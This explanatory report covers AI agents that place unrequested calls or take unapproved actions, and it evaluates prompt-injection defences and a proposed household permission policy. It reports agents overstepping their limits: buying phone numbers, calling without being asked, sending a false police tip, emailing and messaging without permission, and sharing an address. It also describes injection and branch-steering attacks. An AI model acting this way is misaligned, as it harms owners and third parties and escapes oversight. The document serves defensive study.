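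NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling* reports Finn's account that an OpenClaw assistant he had named Henry got a phone number from Twilio, connected itself to ChatGPT's voice service and waited for him to wake up. "He now won't stop calling me," Finn wrote. He also posted a video in which he tells the agent by phone to open YouTube on his computer, and it does.

The video shows an agent carrying out a spoken request, which OpenClaw can do by design. The unusual part of the story happened earlier and rests on Finn's word. It would also have required a good deal of access. A tutorial from Twilio on building a similar assistant starts with a Twilio account, a number that can carry voice calls and a server. Finn's version would have needed roughly this:

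| Step | What the agent would have needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a number | A Twilio account with credit, and a password or access key for it | Finn's account |
| Connect a voice service | An access key for OpenAI's voice models, and a server to link them to the call | Finn's account |
| Wait for morning | A scheduled task, or a process that kept running | Finn's account |
| Ring Finn | His phone number, and no rule against unapproved calls | Finn's account |
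| Open YouTube | Control of his computer | Video |

Some of the rest may have come from control of the computer, for example through saved passwords. One person who replied to Finn attributed it all to "automation + permissions + persistence", which seems about right even if every detail of the story is true.

Two records could settle most of the doubt. Twilio's log would show when the number was bought and when each call began, and the agent's history would show what Finn had asked for the evening before. If he had given it a standing instruction to find new ways of being useful overnight, the call would be much less surprising. Neither NDTV's report nor the later retellings include these records. The blogger expatriotic (2026) calls the episode "most likely staged" in *OpenClaw* but also offers no evidence. Prompted's newsletter *The AI That Called It's Human* adds that the agent had become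 stuck on a task and called to request more control over Finn's computer, a motive that does not appear in NDTV's report.

The technical steps are plausible, because other agents have taken them. Deni Ellis Béchard writes in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* that he told an OpenClaw agent to install whatever it needed to make calls and to call him when it was ready. The agent called before he had finished the article, though in this case he had requested the call.

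*Claude's First Phone Call* (ejfox, 2026) describes a case from 18 January 2026 in which a programmer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether it could be set up to make outgoing calls. The agent found a suitable service, connected it and rang the programmer without warning while they were still typing to each other. The call lasted 17 seconds, and the page links to a recording. The agent had treated a question about whether it could make calls as an instruction to make one. This mistake is easy to make, and fairly harmless when the agent calls its owner.

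These cases also show a weakness in safeguards built into the calling software. The sample code in *How to Make Outgoing Calls with Twilio Voice* (Kamp, 2024) checks whether it is allowed to call a number before dialling. This check restricts the agent's calls when a developer writes the code and the agent cannot change it. But an agent that builds its own phone connection could leave out the check without intending to evade anything. The owner then has to put the limit somewhere the agent cannot edit, or deny the agent the means to buy a phone number.

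### The Echo that asked for confirmation

The evidence is much better for a 2018 incident in which an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The employee sent the sound file back to them, according to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*. The couple had been discussing hardwood floors, according to ABC13's *Amazon* (2018). Amazon confirmed the incident. The family told reporters that Amazon's engineers had found the same events in the device's logs, according to Engadget's *Amazon Echo recorded a conversation and sent it to a random contact* (2018).

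Amazon's statement, reproduced in Mother Jones' *An Amazon Echo Recorded a Family's Private Conversation* (2018), describes four mistakes in a row:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke up.
2. It interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched something in the conversation to a name in the contact list.
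4. It asked whether that name was right, and interpreted more background talk as "right".

Amazon called the chain unlikely, but the four mistakes were related. Once the Echo had woken in the middle of a conversation, it treated everything the couple said to each other as an answer to its questions, and people often say "right" when they talk. The later mistakes were therefore much more likely than if the device had woken in a quiet room. Multiplying the chances of the four mistakes as if they were unrelated would understate the chance of the whole chain. If each had a chance of one in 1,000, for example, the result would be one in a trillion.

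The spoken confirmation failed for the same reason as in the *Alexa versus Alexa* attacks, because the answer came through the same microphone. It was also poorly worded, since "[Contact name], right?" checked who should get the message but not whether anybody wanted to send one. Confirmation through a second channel would probably have stopped the message.

Android Authority's *Amazon Echo device recorded and sent a family's conversation without their consent* (2018) compares the incident to a pocket dial, an accidental call made when something presses a phone's buttons. The comparison fits the cause, but the result could have been worse because the family's Alexa devices also controlled the heating, lights and security.

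### How often speakers wake by mistake

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) measured how often smart speakers activate without their wake word, the first mistake that can lead to an unrequested action. The researchers put seven speakers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, just over a million words. The speakers used assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. A camera recorded when each speaker's listening light came on, and the researchers counted an activation as false if the wake word did not appear in the subtitles within 20 seconds before or after it. They ran the experiment twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where one of the speakers was not on sale.

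The study reports up to 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words. A single speaker in an ordinary home would probably have fewer. The worst speaker in the American tests, Harman Kardon's Invoke, activated by mistake at 54 different points in the shows. Every show was played twice, so its rate was between 0.2 and 0.4 false activations per hour of dialogue, depending on how many of those points triggered it both times. The 0.95 figure may describe an unusually bad combination of show and speaker, or a total across several speakers.

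TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident* reported an older, better-known figure: speakers could activate by mistake up to 19 times a day. This appears to come from early results by Dubois and colleagues, who now label them preliminary. Both figures depend on how much talk the speaker hears, so a household that watches television all evening will have more false activations than one that is out at work.

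Some of the phrases that woke the speakers sounded like the wake word, but many didn't clearly resemble it. Most false activations were also hard to reproduce. When the researchers replayed the same passage, a typical activation recurred less than a quarter of the time. An owner therefore can't prevent false activations by learning which words to avoid. A minority recurred reliably, including about a fifth of those on the Google Home Mini. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers*, published a collection of more than 350 verified triggers, which developers can use to test new wake-word detectors.

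Amazon's Echo Dots reacted to some passages less often when Dubois and colleagues replayed them three months later. The researchers suspect that Amazon's system was adapting to the audio it received, but they could not inspect it to check.

A smart speaker that activates by mistake usually picks up nothing it can act on. In the Portland case, three more mistakes had to follow before anything left the house, and the study did not count how often that happens. The tests also predate assistants built on language models. Older assistants recognised a fairly narrow set of commands, so most background talk matched none of them. A language model can find a plausible request in much looser wording, which makes it pleasant to use but could also turn accidental activations into actions more often. But it may be better at detecting that two people are talking to each other. The 2020 figures can't show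 which effect is larger, so new measurements are needed.

### Phones that dial emergency services

Phones and watches have been making calls by mistake for years with no language model involved. Android's Emergency SOS feature dials emergency services after five presses of the power button, which can happen in a pocket or bag. In June 2023 Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council said the feature was contributing significantly to record numbers of 999 calls. Devon and Cornwall Police received 169 silent calls between midnight and 7 p.m. on one Sunday, according to AppleInsider's *Android has an emergency call false positive problem too*. That total includes any silent calls unrelated to Android.

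Operators can't ignore a silent call, because the caller may be unable to speak. Each one can take up to 20 minutes to deal with, according to 9to5Google. At 20 minutes each, the 169 calls would have taken about 56 hours of operators' time. Police in Scotland reported the same problem, as did police in Ontario, according to PhoneArena's *Cops ask Android users to disable Emergency SOS over accidental 911 calls*.

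Any one phone must have only a tiny chance of misdialing on a given day, but the calls added up because an update gave the same shortcut to a very large number of phones. A mistake too rare for an agent's developers to notice in testing could reach the public in the same way.

According to Shahid's *Police Forces Over the World Have Started Warning Users*, Google first said that phone makers would have to resolve the problem. It later started requiring users to touch and hold the screen before the call goes through. Android Central's *Android's Emergency SOS mishap is now a thing of the past* points out that this could delay someone in a real emergency. This confirmation is better than the Echo's because it requires a different kind of input from the original trigger. Repeated knocks on a side button don't also produce a long press on the correct part of the screen, whereas a conversation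 that sounds like a command can easily contain the confirming word "right".

iPhones and Apple Watches can call for help after they detect a car crash or a fall, and these features have also made false calls. Here the designer has less room for an extra step, since an unconscious person cannot confirm anything. A household agent that books restaurants has no such excuse for dialling first and asking later.

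A silent call to emergency services sounds like a mistake, but a voice agent could answer the operator's questions and describe an emergency that doesn't exist.

### Agents that contacted other people

Something similar happened in writing in July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to think up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page had a tip form, where the model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description.

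Nobody investigated the tip, because it was marked as spam. Police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

The test instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not cover ordinary forms. A list of forbidden actions will usually have gaps like this. An allowlist avoids them because it blocks anything not listed. Even an explicit ban on submitting forms might not have been enough. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the same time that one of its agents had submitted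 a federal form after being told not to.

Private owners have had similar trouble. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. It sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife, and others to random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the software was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. The article does not explain why OpenClaw sent the messages. A limit of, say, ten messages an hour would have contained the damage whatever the cause, and a limit on calls would work the same way.

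In September, Matt Robb let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. It agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb says he found out only after the buyer had come to his building and waited. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that, according to a Meta executive, Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission correctly in earlier complaints of this kind. Meta was still investigating Robb's case. He may have approved the pickup without realising what he was agreeing to, or Muse may have gone beyond what he approved. A record of the exact question on his screen and his answer would show which happened.

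Telling an agent to ask first does not always work. Willison (2026) quotes a post by an OpenClaw user who had told the agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete emails in bulk. The user couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. An agent with a phone line could place many calls in that time.

Anthropic has also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission in order to finish its tasks. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* describes such cases as rare. Unlike Boyd's flood of messages, these emails served the user's goal. An agent asked to rearrange a dinner might similarly phone the other guests without asking, which some owners would welcome and others would find deeply embarrassing.

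### Why the stories give no rate

Each of these incidents shows at most that something can happen. The Echo case does this well, since there was a recording, a recipient and an explanation from the manufacturer. Finn's does it poorly. But even a perfectly documented incident supplies only the top half of a fraction:

rate = unrequested calls / all the occasions on which the agent could have made one

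Nobody has published the denominator needed to calculate how often agents make unrequested calls, and the numerator is incomplete. Owners may post about an odd call from an agent, but they have nothing to post when their agent behaves normally. People who receive an unwanted call may not know that an agent made it.

Larger collections have the same problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Anthropic's own published documents supplied 21 of them, but this may have more to do with how much Anthropic discloses than with how its models compare with others. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Cross cites a survey by the company Salt Security in which nearly half of security and technology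 professionals reported a confirmed or suspected unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. The survey would count an organisation with one suspicious event in ten million actions the same as one with a confirmed event every day.

Searching complete records comes closer to showing how often incidents happen. When Anthropic looked for cases of its models breaking into outside computer systems, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, or roughly one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. These were tests of hacking ability, so the figure doesn't apply to phone calls, but the same method would work for them.

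The number of calls available to study is growing fast. Muse began making calls for paying users in November 2026, according to *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026). A rival service, CALL-E, asks the user to approve the plan for each call before it dials, according to a company announcement, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). If the software enforces that step, comparing approvals with the phone provider's log would reveal any call that nobody approved.

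If a company checked n independent calls in this way and found no unrequested ones, the formula for repeated attacks would give an upper limit of about 3/n on the true rate, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one call in 1,000 was unrequested, the company would need to check about 3,000 calls and find no unrequested ones. A service with millions of users could collect that many calls in a day, but a household whose agent made ten calls a week would need almost six years.

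## Permission limits for calling and device tools, and how well they work

An owner can try to prevent unwanted phone calls and device actions in three ways: by telling the model what not to do, by using a classifier to look for prompt injections in the model's input, or by having ordinary software check each tool call before it runs. Only the software check is a permission boundary, because it can still block a tool call after an attacker has persuaded the model to make it.

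### Instructions, classifiers and enforced limits

*AIRGuard* (2026) tested the same policy as an instruction in the model's prompt and as a rule enforced by software outside the model. The prompt instruction reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 17%, while enforcement reduced it to 4%. Enforcement also lowered the paper's measure of useful work from 86% to 75%.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared more kinds of defence. They gave two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, 13 tasks in which a tool result contained an attacker's instruction. A separate program checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. In the table, the first figure is for the smaller model and the second for the larger. "Marking" means labelling outside text so the model can recognise it.

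| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Written warning | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Warning and marking | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
| Marking and a classifier | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Basic checks on the values in each call | 10% / 21% | 73% / 100% |
| Stricter checks on the values | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
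| Limits tied to the user's task | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% |
| Task limits, marking and a classifier | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

The classifier did much better than the written warning and stopped every attack on the larger model. But the researchers used a fixed set of attacks and did not rewrite them to get past it. Instructions and classifiers generally do far worse against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them in more than 90% of attempts.

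A classifier also has to judge an instruction partly from its wording, which may not show whether the instruction is malicious. Siu and colleagues give the example of a request to delete a particular file, which could come from an owner tidying up or an attacker trying to cause damage. A request to unlock the front door is just as ambiguous.

The list of permitted tools did badly because many attacks used a permitted tool with the wrong details. A rule that lets an agent dial without checking the number has the same gap. Aljumaily and colleagues also ran 33 harmful tool-call variants through the software checks alone. The tool list let through 27 of them, the basic checks 18, the stricter checks 6 and the task limits 1. Some variants used addresses with deceptive endings, much like the numbers that got past OpenClaw's faulty allowlist.

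With the task limits in place, the larger model still proposed the attacker's call in 84% of attempts, but only 8% went through. All of these involved one task, in which the agent put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. Software can restrict who receives a report more easily than it can check whether the report is true. Similarly, an agent with permission to phone the owner's sister could still tell her something false.

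The smaller model completed more ordinary tasks with the task limits than without them. With no defence, it took unauthorised actions in 40% of ordinary tasks, even with no attacker involved, and the limits blocked these actions too. The same limits could therefore prevent some calls that nobody requested.

Researchers have done less to test enforced limits against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers tried only one such attack, on a small model, and acknowledge that the attack may have been weak.

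A less obvious weakness of Progent is that a language model writes its rules. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) had 15 openly available models write the rules for their own agents, and attacks succeeded on 14 of them. Within the two model families they compared by size, larger models did not write safer rules. For a household, it seems better for a person to set the rules once and for code to enforce them. *NOMOS* (2026) describes how to turn a written policy into rules that software checks for errors in advance and then applies without calling a model.

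Newer models resist familiar attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 with no outside defence, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. They warn that stronger attacks might still work. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who adapted had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. The rate would have reached about 99% after 100 independent attempts, so the outcomes of the attempts were correlated.

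David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully fixed, and advises developers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it. He suggests that a language model may not suit a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. An agent that can unlock a front door is close to being such a system unless something other than the model ultimately controls the lock.

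### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to limit what an agent can do through its design. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans but never sees outside content and another that reads that content but cannot use tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. If the owner says, "Find the plumber's number in his email and ring him to confirm the time," the first model plans the search and the call, and the second reads the number from the email.

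1. The planning model sees the owner's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts a phone number and calls it.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
3. The second model reads the email and returns a phone number. If the email also contains an instruction to unlock the door, this model has no tool to do so, and the program has no step for it.
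4. The interpreter labels the number with where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before the call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the number and its label. It can refuse to dial a number that came from an email.

The policy check is necessary because the email can still supply a false number. Separating the models stops an attacker from adding an action, but the attacker may be able to change the details of an action the owner wanted.

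On AgentDojo, a common test of agents that read hostile content, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Xu and colleagues got much worse results on the same test with their 15 models, most of which were small enough to run on local equipment:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per task |
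|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Only 20 of 13,935 attempted attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But the small models often wrote programs that would not run, and one did so in up to 68% of tasks. Better models reduce this problem. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

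CaMeL also struggles when an agent has to change its plan because of what it finds during a task. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on open-ended tasks of this kind, such as shopping and everyday errands, and finds that nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on older tests struggle. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model, so it is little reassurance that no attack succeeded either.

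### What later systems add

CapLite, which Xu and colleagues built, has a simpler rule. The agent must choose its actions before it reads any outside content, and every detail that decides whom or what an action affects must appear in the user's own request. If the user reads out a plumber's number, the agent can call it. If the number appears only in an email, CapLite asks the user to confirm. CapLite does not restrict the wording of messages, so an email could still affect what the agent says to the plumber.

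CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, which makes it awkward to express a rule about order, such as "never unlock the door until the owner has approved it". If a plan lacks the approval step, CaMeLoT can reject it and send it back to the planning model for repair.

A fixed plan can still contain choices that an attacker can exploit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen, calls this branch steering. The attacker supplies false information so that the agent follows a legitimate part of the plan at the wrong time. If an owner's plan is to open the door when a courier arrives, an attacker can get the door opened by falsely reporting a courier, so the owner has to approve each opening.

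Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present *GreyZone*, a benchmark for automated attack services, which companies use to look for weaknesses in their own agents. They ran four such services against ten existing open-source applications, with 46 attack goals, and checked records of what each agent had actually done. The services succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of their runs.

Six of the goals involved a smart-home agent, including using its camera feed to make it unlock a door and getting it to reveal the code that disarms the alarm. None of the 72 runs against it succeeded, even though the agents in most of the applications used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly weak model. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each indirect attack had only one chance to plant an instruction, and Zhou and colleagues say a failed attack does not show that an agent is secure.

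In one of their case studies, an employee with no right to see a confidential memo asked an office agent to get it from a second, private agent. The office agent refused. The employee then pasted in a quotation, supposedly from a project leader, giving permission, and the agent accepted it without checking. It asked the private agent for the details without saying who wanted them, then posted the answer in a group chat. The attack service used in this case had failed at the same goal in all three of its runs in the main test.

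In another case, text in an invoice made a banking agent choose the attacker as the payee. The test ended when the agent asked the user to confirm, so the researchers correctly recorded no theft. But a real user who had just asked to pay a bill might well have said yes. The confirmation would need to show prominently that the payee was not the company on the invoice.

### When the outside input is a live conversation

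CaMeL needs a trusted request before the agent reads anything else. A stranger's call doesn't provide one, but the owner can give it in advance, for example "Take messages, and offer callers a free slot on Thursday." A planning model could turn this into a program with one branch for messages and another for appointments. A second model would talk to the caller and return only the details the program needs, such as a name and one of three times. The caller could not add a step, such as unlocking the door, but could choose either branch, so the owner should include only branches that any stranger may use.

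Outgoing calls fit CaMeL better, because the owner's request comes before the conversation. The owner might ask for a table for four at seven, or at half past if seven is full. If the restaurant then asks for a deposit, the plan may have no branch for it, in which case the agent has to check with the owner or give up. Phone conversations consist largely of untrusted content, and Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks in which such content has to drive an important action the deepest open problem for these defences.

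The model that listens to a stranger cannot also be the planner that is protected from untrusted input, because the stranger's words are part of its input. GPT-Live's use of separate voice and second models could help, but only if the second model receives the caller's words as data, not as instructions. If the software takes the task from a transcript of the call, the caller is effectively writing the request.

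Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure in text. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants that contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent put the resulting text into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers then gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and blocked any instruction that contained material from a tool. This lowered the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero in a larger test. It also reduced completion of professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

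A kitchen microphone is harder to protect than a phone line that only strangers use. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but software listening in a kitchen must first determine whether the request came from the user. None of these tests used live speech, so the effect on a real conversation is unknown.

### A permission policy for the household agent

*aiAuthZ* (2026) reduces the problem to whether a specific caller may perform a specific action. One of its examples is a voice bot that transfers money in response to a phone call. The policy below applies that question to the hypothetical household agent. Its numbers are starting points, and software outside the model enforces every rule.

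| Source of the request | Allowed at once | Allowed after approval on the owner's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified caller | Leave a message | Nothing |
| Caller who has entered the owner's PIN | Hear today's calendar | Hear messages, place a call, unlock the door |
| Anyone near the microphone | Lights, timers, heating within a set range | Hear messages, place a call, unlock the door |
| Text in a message or on a web page | Nothing | Nothing |

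Text can supply a detail for something the owner has asked for, such as the plumber's number, but it cannot start an action.

The agent may call only numbers that the owner has saved or approved. The software compares the whole number with the saved ones, and approval of a new number covers one call. The policy blocks premium-rate and foreign numbers even if the owner approves them in the app, so an owner who needs to call abroad has to change the setting in advance. It makes sense to set the same block with the phone provider in case the household software fails.

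Calls are limited to ten a day and ten minutes each, with a daily budget of £5. Before dialling, the software works out the longest call it can allow:

minutes allowed = the smaller of 10 and (budget left ÷ price per minute)

It sets that money aside immediately, so two simultaneous calls cannot spend the same £5. If it does not know the price, it refuses the call. By comparison, a two-hour call, the longest OpenAI's service allows, would cost £480 at £4 a minute.

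The caps do not apply to emergency calls, which have their own rules. Phone callers and messages cannot start one. If someone near the microphone asks for emergency services, a fixed announcement gives the household ten seconds to cancel with a button. A spoken "cancel" does not count, because it might come from the television. If nobody cancels, the software connects the room directly to the operator and keeps the model off the line, so the model cannot report a nonexistent emergency.

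The agent cannot buy a phone number, open an account with a phone provider or edit the policy. An instruction cannot guarantee this, so the passwords and the policy have to be on a separate system that the agent cannot log in to, and the agent must not have another tool that can do any of these things. For example, an agent with a saved credit card and an unrestricted web browser could sign up for a second phone service. *aiAuthZ* similarly recommends keeping authorisation separate from the agent and disabling tools that overlap with the controlled ones.

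When the software refuses a request, it should tell the model only that the policy does not permit the request. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) examines how a hint in an error message can lead an agent to bypass a refusal, even when the hint is honest and there is no attacker. A message such as "number blocked, try another provider" would be useful after a technical fault but harmful after a deliberate refusal.

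For second-channel confirmation, code fills in a fixed template and shows the message on the owner's locked phone: "Unlock the front door? Requested through the kitchen microphone at 14:32." The model cannot add to the message or translate it, which rules out the tricks used on Gemini. The approval works once, for that door, and expires after a minute. If any detail changes, the software asks again. A caller's claim that the owner has already agreed has no effect. Narisetty and colleagues point to a precedent in the phone network, which once carried control tones on the same channel as speech. Callers could forge the tones, and the industry moved the signals to a separate channel.

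The log records the input that led to each request, the proposed tool call, the decision and the result. The agent can add entries but not change existing ones. Refused requests are worth keeping because a run of failures can be an early warning of an attack. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine one.

The off switch is in the owner's app and on the device. It bypasses the model to end current calls, cancel scheduled ones, and withdraw the agent's access to the door and messages, but it leaves the emergency rule working.

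### Four requests under the policy

A man phones, says he is the owner's brother and asks the agent to let him in. The model accepts his claim and requests the unlock tool, but the software refuses because the caller is unverified. It doesn't notify the owner, so a stranger cannot send repeated prompts until the owner gives in. The caller can still occupy the line for ten minutes or leave a message containing a prompt injection. He learns little, because the agent cannot look up private information during his call, a restriction that also worked well in the Aegis tests. If he has the PIN, he can hear the calendar and trigger an approval prompt, but the door stays locked unless the owner approves.

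Suppose a home agent must get the owner's approval on their phone before unlocking a door, but can switch off lights without approval. If a video playing in the kitchen says, "Unlock the front door," the owner can refuse the request, but might approve it if they assume their partner made it. A command in the video could also switch off the lights without anyone's approval. Checking for a second speaker would not help if nobody else is talking while the video plays.

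The third request comes in an email, which says that the boiler repair has been rescheduled and asks the agent to call a number to confirm. If the owner has only asked for a summary, the software refuses the call. If the owner has asked the agent to arrange the repair, the phone shows the full number with a note that it came from an email and is not a saved contact. The software blocks a premium-rate number outright. It cannot check whether an ordinary number belongs to the plumber or to a fraudster, so the owner has to recognise it or look it up. It also cannot check whether the repair has really been rescheduled, so the agent might repeat a false time to the household.

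The policy is least effective against commands that the agent reads aloud. Suppose the owner asks for the day's messages, and one contains a command for the older voice assistant to open the garage. The agent reads the message aloud and the older assistant obeys. The policy doesn't block this because the agent is allowed to speak. Software could remove the older assistant's wake word from anything the agent says, but similar-sounding words might still activate it. The reliable fix is to prevent the older assistant from opening the garage, or to make it ask for approval on the owner's phone.

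### How real products compare

The products described earlier contain parts of this policy, but they put the checks in different places.

| Product | Limits it provides | What the household policy does differently |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Incoming calls off until the owner enables them; optional allowlist based on caller ID; spoken confirmation in several kinds of voice session | Uses a PIN and confirms on a separate device |
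| OpenAI's phone service | Outgoing calls off until OpenAI enables them; two-hour limit; sample code accepts any caller | Gives unverified callers almost no rights and ends calls after ten minutes |
| Gemini | Asks for approval before risky operations | Has fixed code write the question |
| CALL-E | Asks the user to approve the plan for each call | Adds limits that approval cannot override |
| Retell AI | Optional filters for harmful speech and manipulation | Makes the limits compulsory and checks actions, not just words |

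A developer using general-purpose tools may start with fewer safeguards. The three agent toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited did not, by default, check the values in tool calls against a policy. OpenAI, at least, clearly tells developers to enforce permissions in their own code, although the sample server does not enforce them.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes guidance for software developers, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OWASP also warns that a model used to screen for injections is itself vulnerable to them. This is a good reason not to let a classifier approve a call or unlock a door.

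At a conference in June, Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security, argued that allowlists have sometimes made attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already approved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In other cases, an agent's own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it. Both problems are reasons for the household policy's stricter rules, which check the number as well as the dialling tool and keep the policy out of the agent's reach.

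Fogel also discussed Meta's rule of thumb that, unless a person approves, an agent should have no more than two of the following in one session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The household agent has all three if it can read messages while talking to a stranger. Under the policy, an unverified caller's session has no access to private data, so it meets the rule. But Fogel cautioned that attacks can work with only two of the three. For example, a burglar who wants the agent to open the door does not need private data.

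### What the limits cost

Checking a number against a list takes a computer almost no time. Extra model calls take much longer, and the delay matters more on the phone than in email because the other person is waiting in silence. In Narisetty and colleagues' tests, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended agent. Asking the agent's owner for approval can take even longer, and a restaurant may hang up before the owner responds. The agent should therefore get approval before it dials, including limits on reservation times and deposits.

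Legitimate requests will also fail. In the same tests, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Under the household policy, a visitor without the PIN cannot get in while the owner is on a plane, and a plumber who calls back from a new number can only leave a message. The policy is meant to cause some of these refusals, but others will annoy the owner enough to loosen it, so it helps to allow harmless actions, such as switching on a light, without a prompt.

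Frequent prompts can also make approval less reliable. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this with a formula for the chance h that a reviewer catches a bad request:

h = 0.9 × (the larger of 0.3 and 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

Here L is the average number of prompts per ordinary task, and k counts earlier prompts and attempts in the attack. With 0.6 prompts per task, the reviewer catches about 74% of first requests but only 36% of those that follow ten earlier ones. The researchers assumed these numbers rather than measuring them on people, but the formula shows how an attacker could benefit from asking again.

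In the simulation, when human approval was the only defence, a hijacked agent that could keep asking always got a seriously harmful action approved. Refusing everything after the first prompt in a task lowered the agent's success rate to 17.3%. With strict task limits behind the approval step, no seriously harmful action went through. The household policy could similarly allow three prompts an hour and then refuse further requests until the owner opens the app. But a noisy television could use up the three prompts just before someone needs the door opened, so the owner should always carry a key.

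In the simulation, requiring human approval for only the most dangerous actions added no protection, because the task limits had already blocked every unauthorised one. Approval did help with less dangerous actions taken after the agent had read outside content. Unlocking a front door is different because the software often cannot tell whether the speaker has the right to open it, so the approval itself authorises the action.

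The emergency rule has the most difficult trade-off. If the software waited for approval on a phone, someone who had fallen might not be able to reach the phone, but if it acted on any call for help, it could call an ambulance in response to dialogue from a television drama. The countdown prevents false calls only when someone is there to press the button. An owner who lives alone and is at risk of falling may reasonably accept more false calls than a family whose television is always on. A household that is out all day could turn the rule off until someone comes home.

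Limits can also block urgent calls to people other than the emergency services, such as a doctor, a neighbour with a spare key or a poison helpline. The owner can save these numbers in advance and let anyone near the microphone call them without approval. A prankster or a recording could then disturb the neighbour, but the limit of ten calls a day would restrict how often. The household should still keep an ordinary phone that works without the agent, because a power cut or a failed internet connection would disable the agent.
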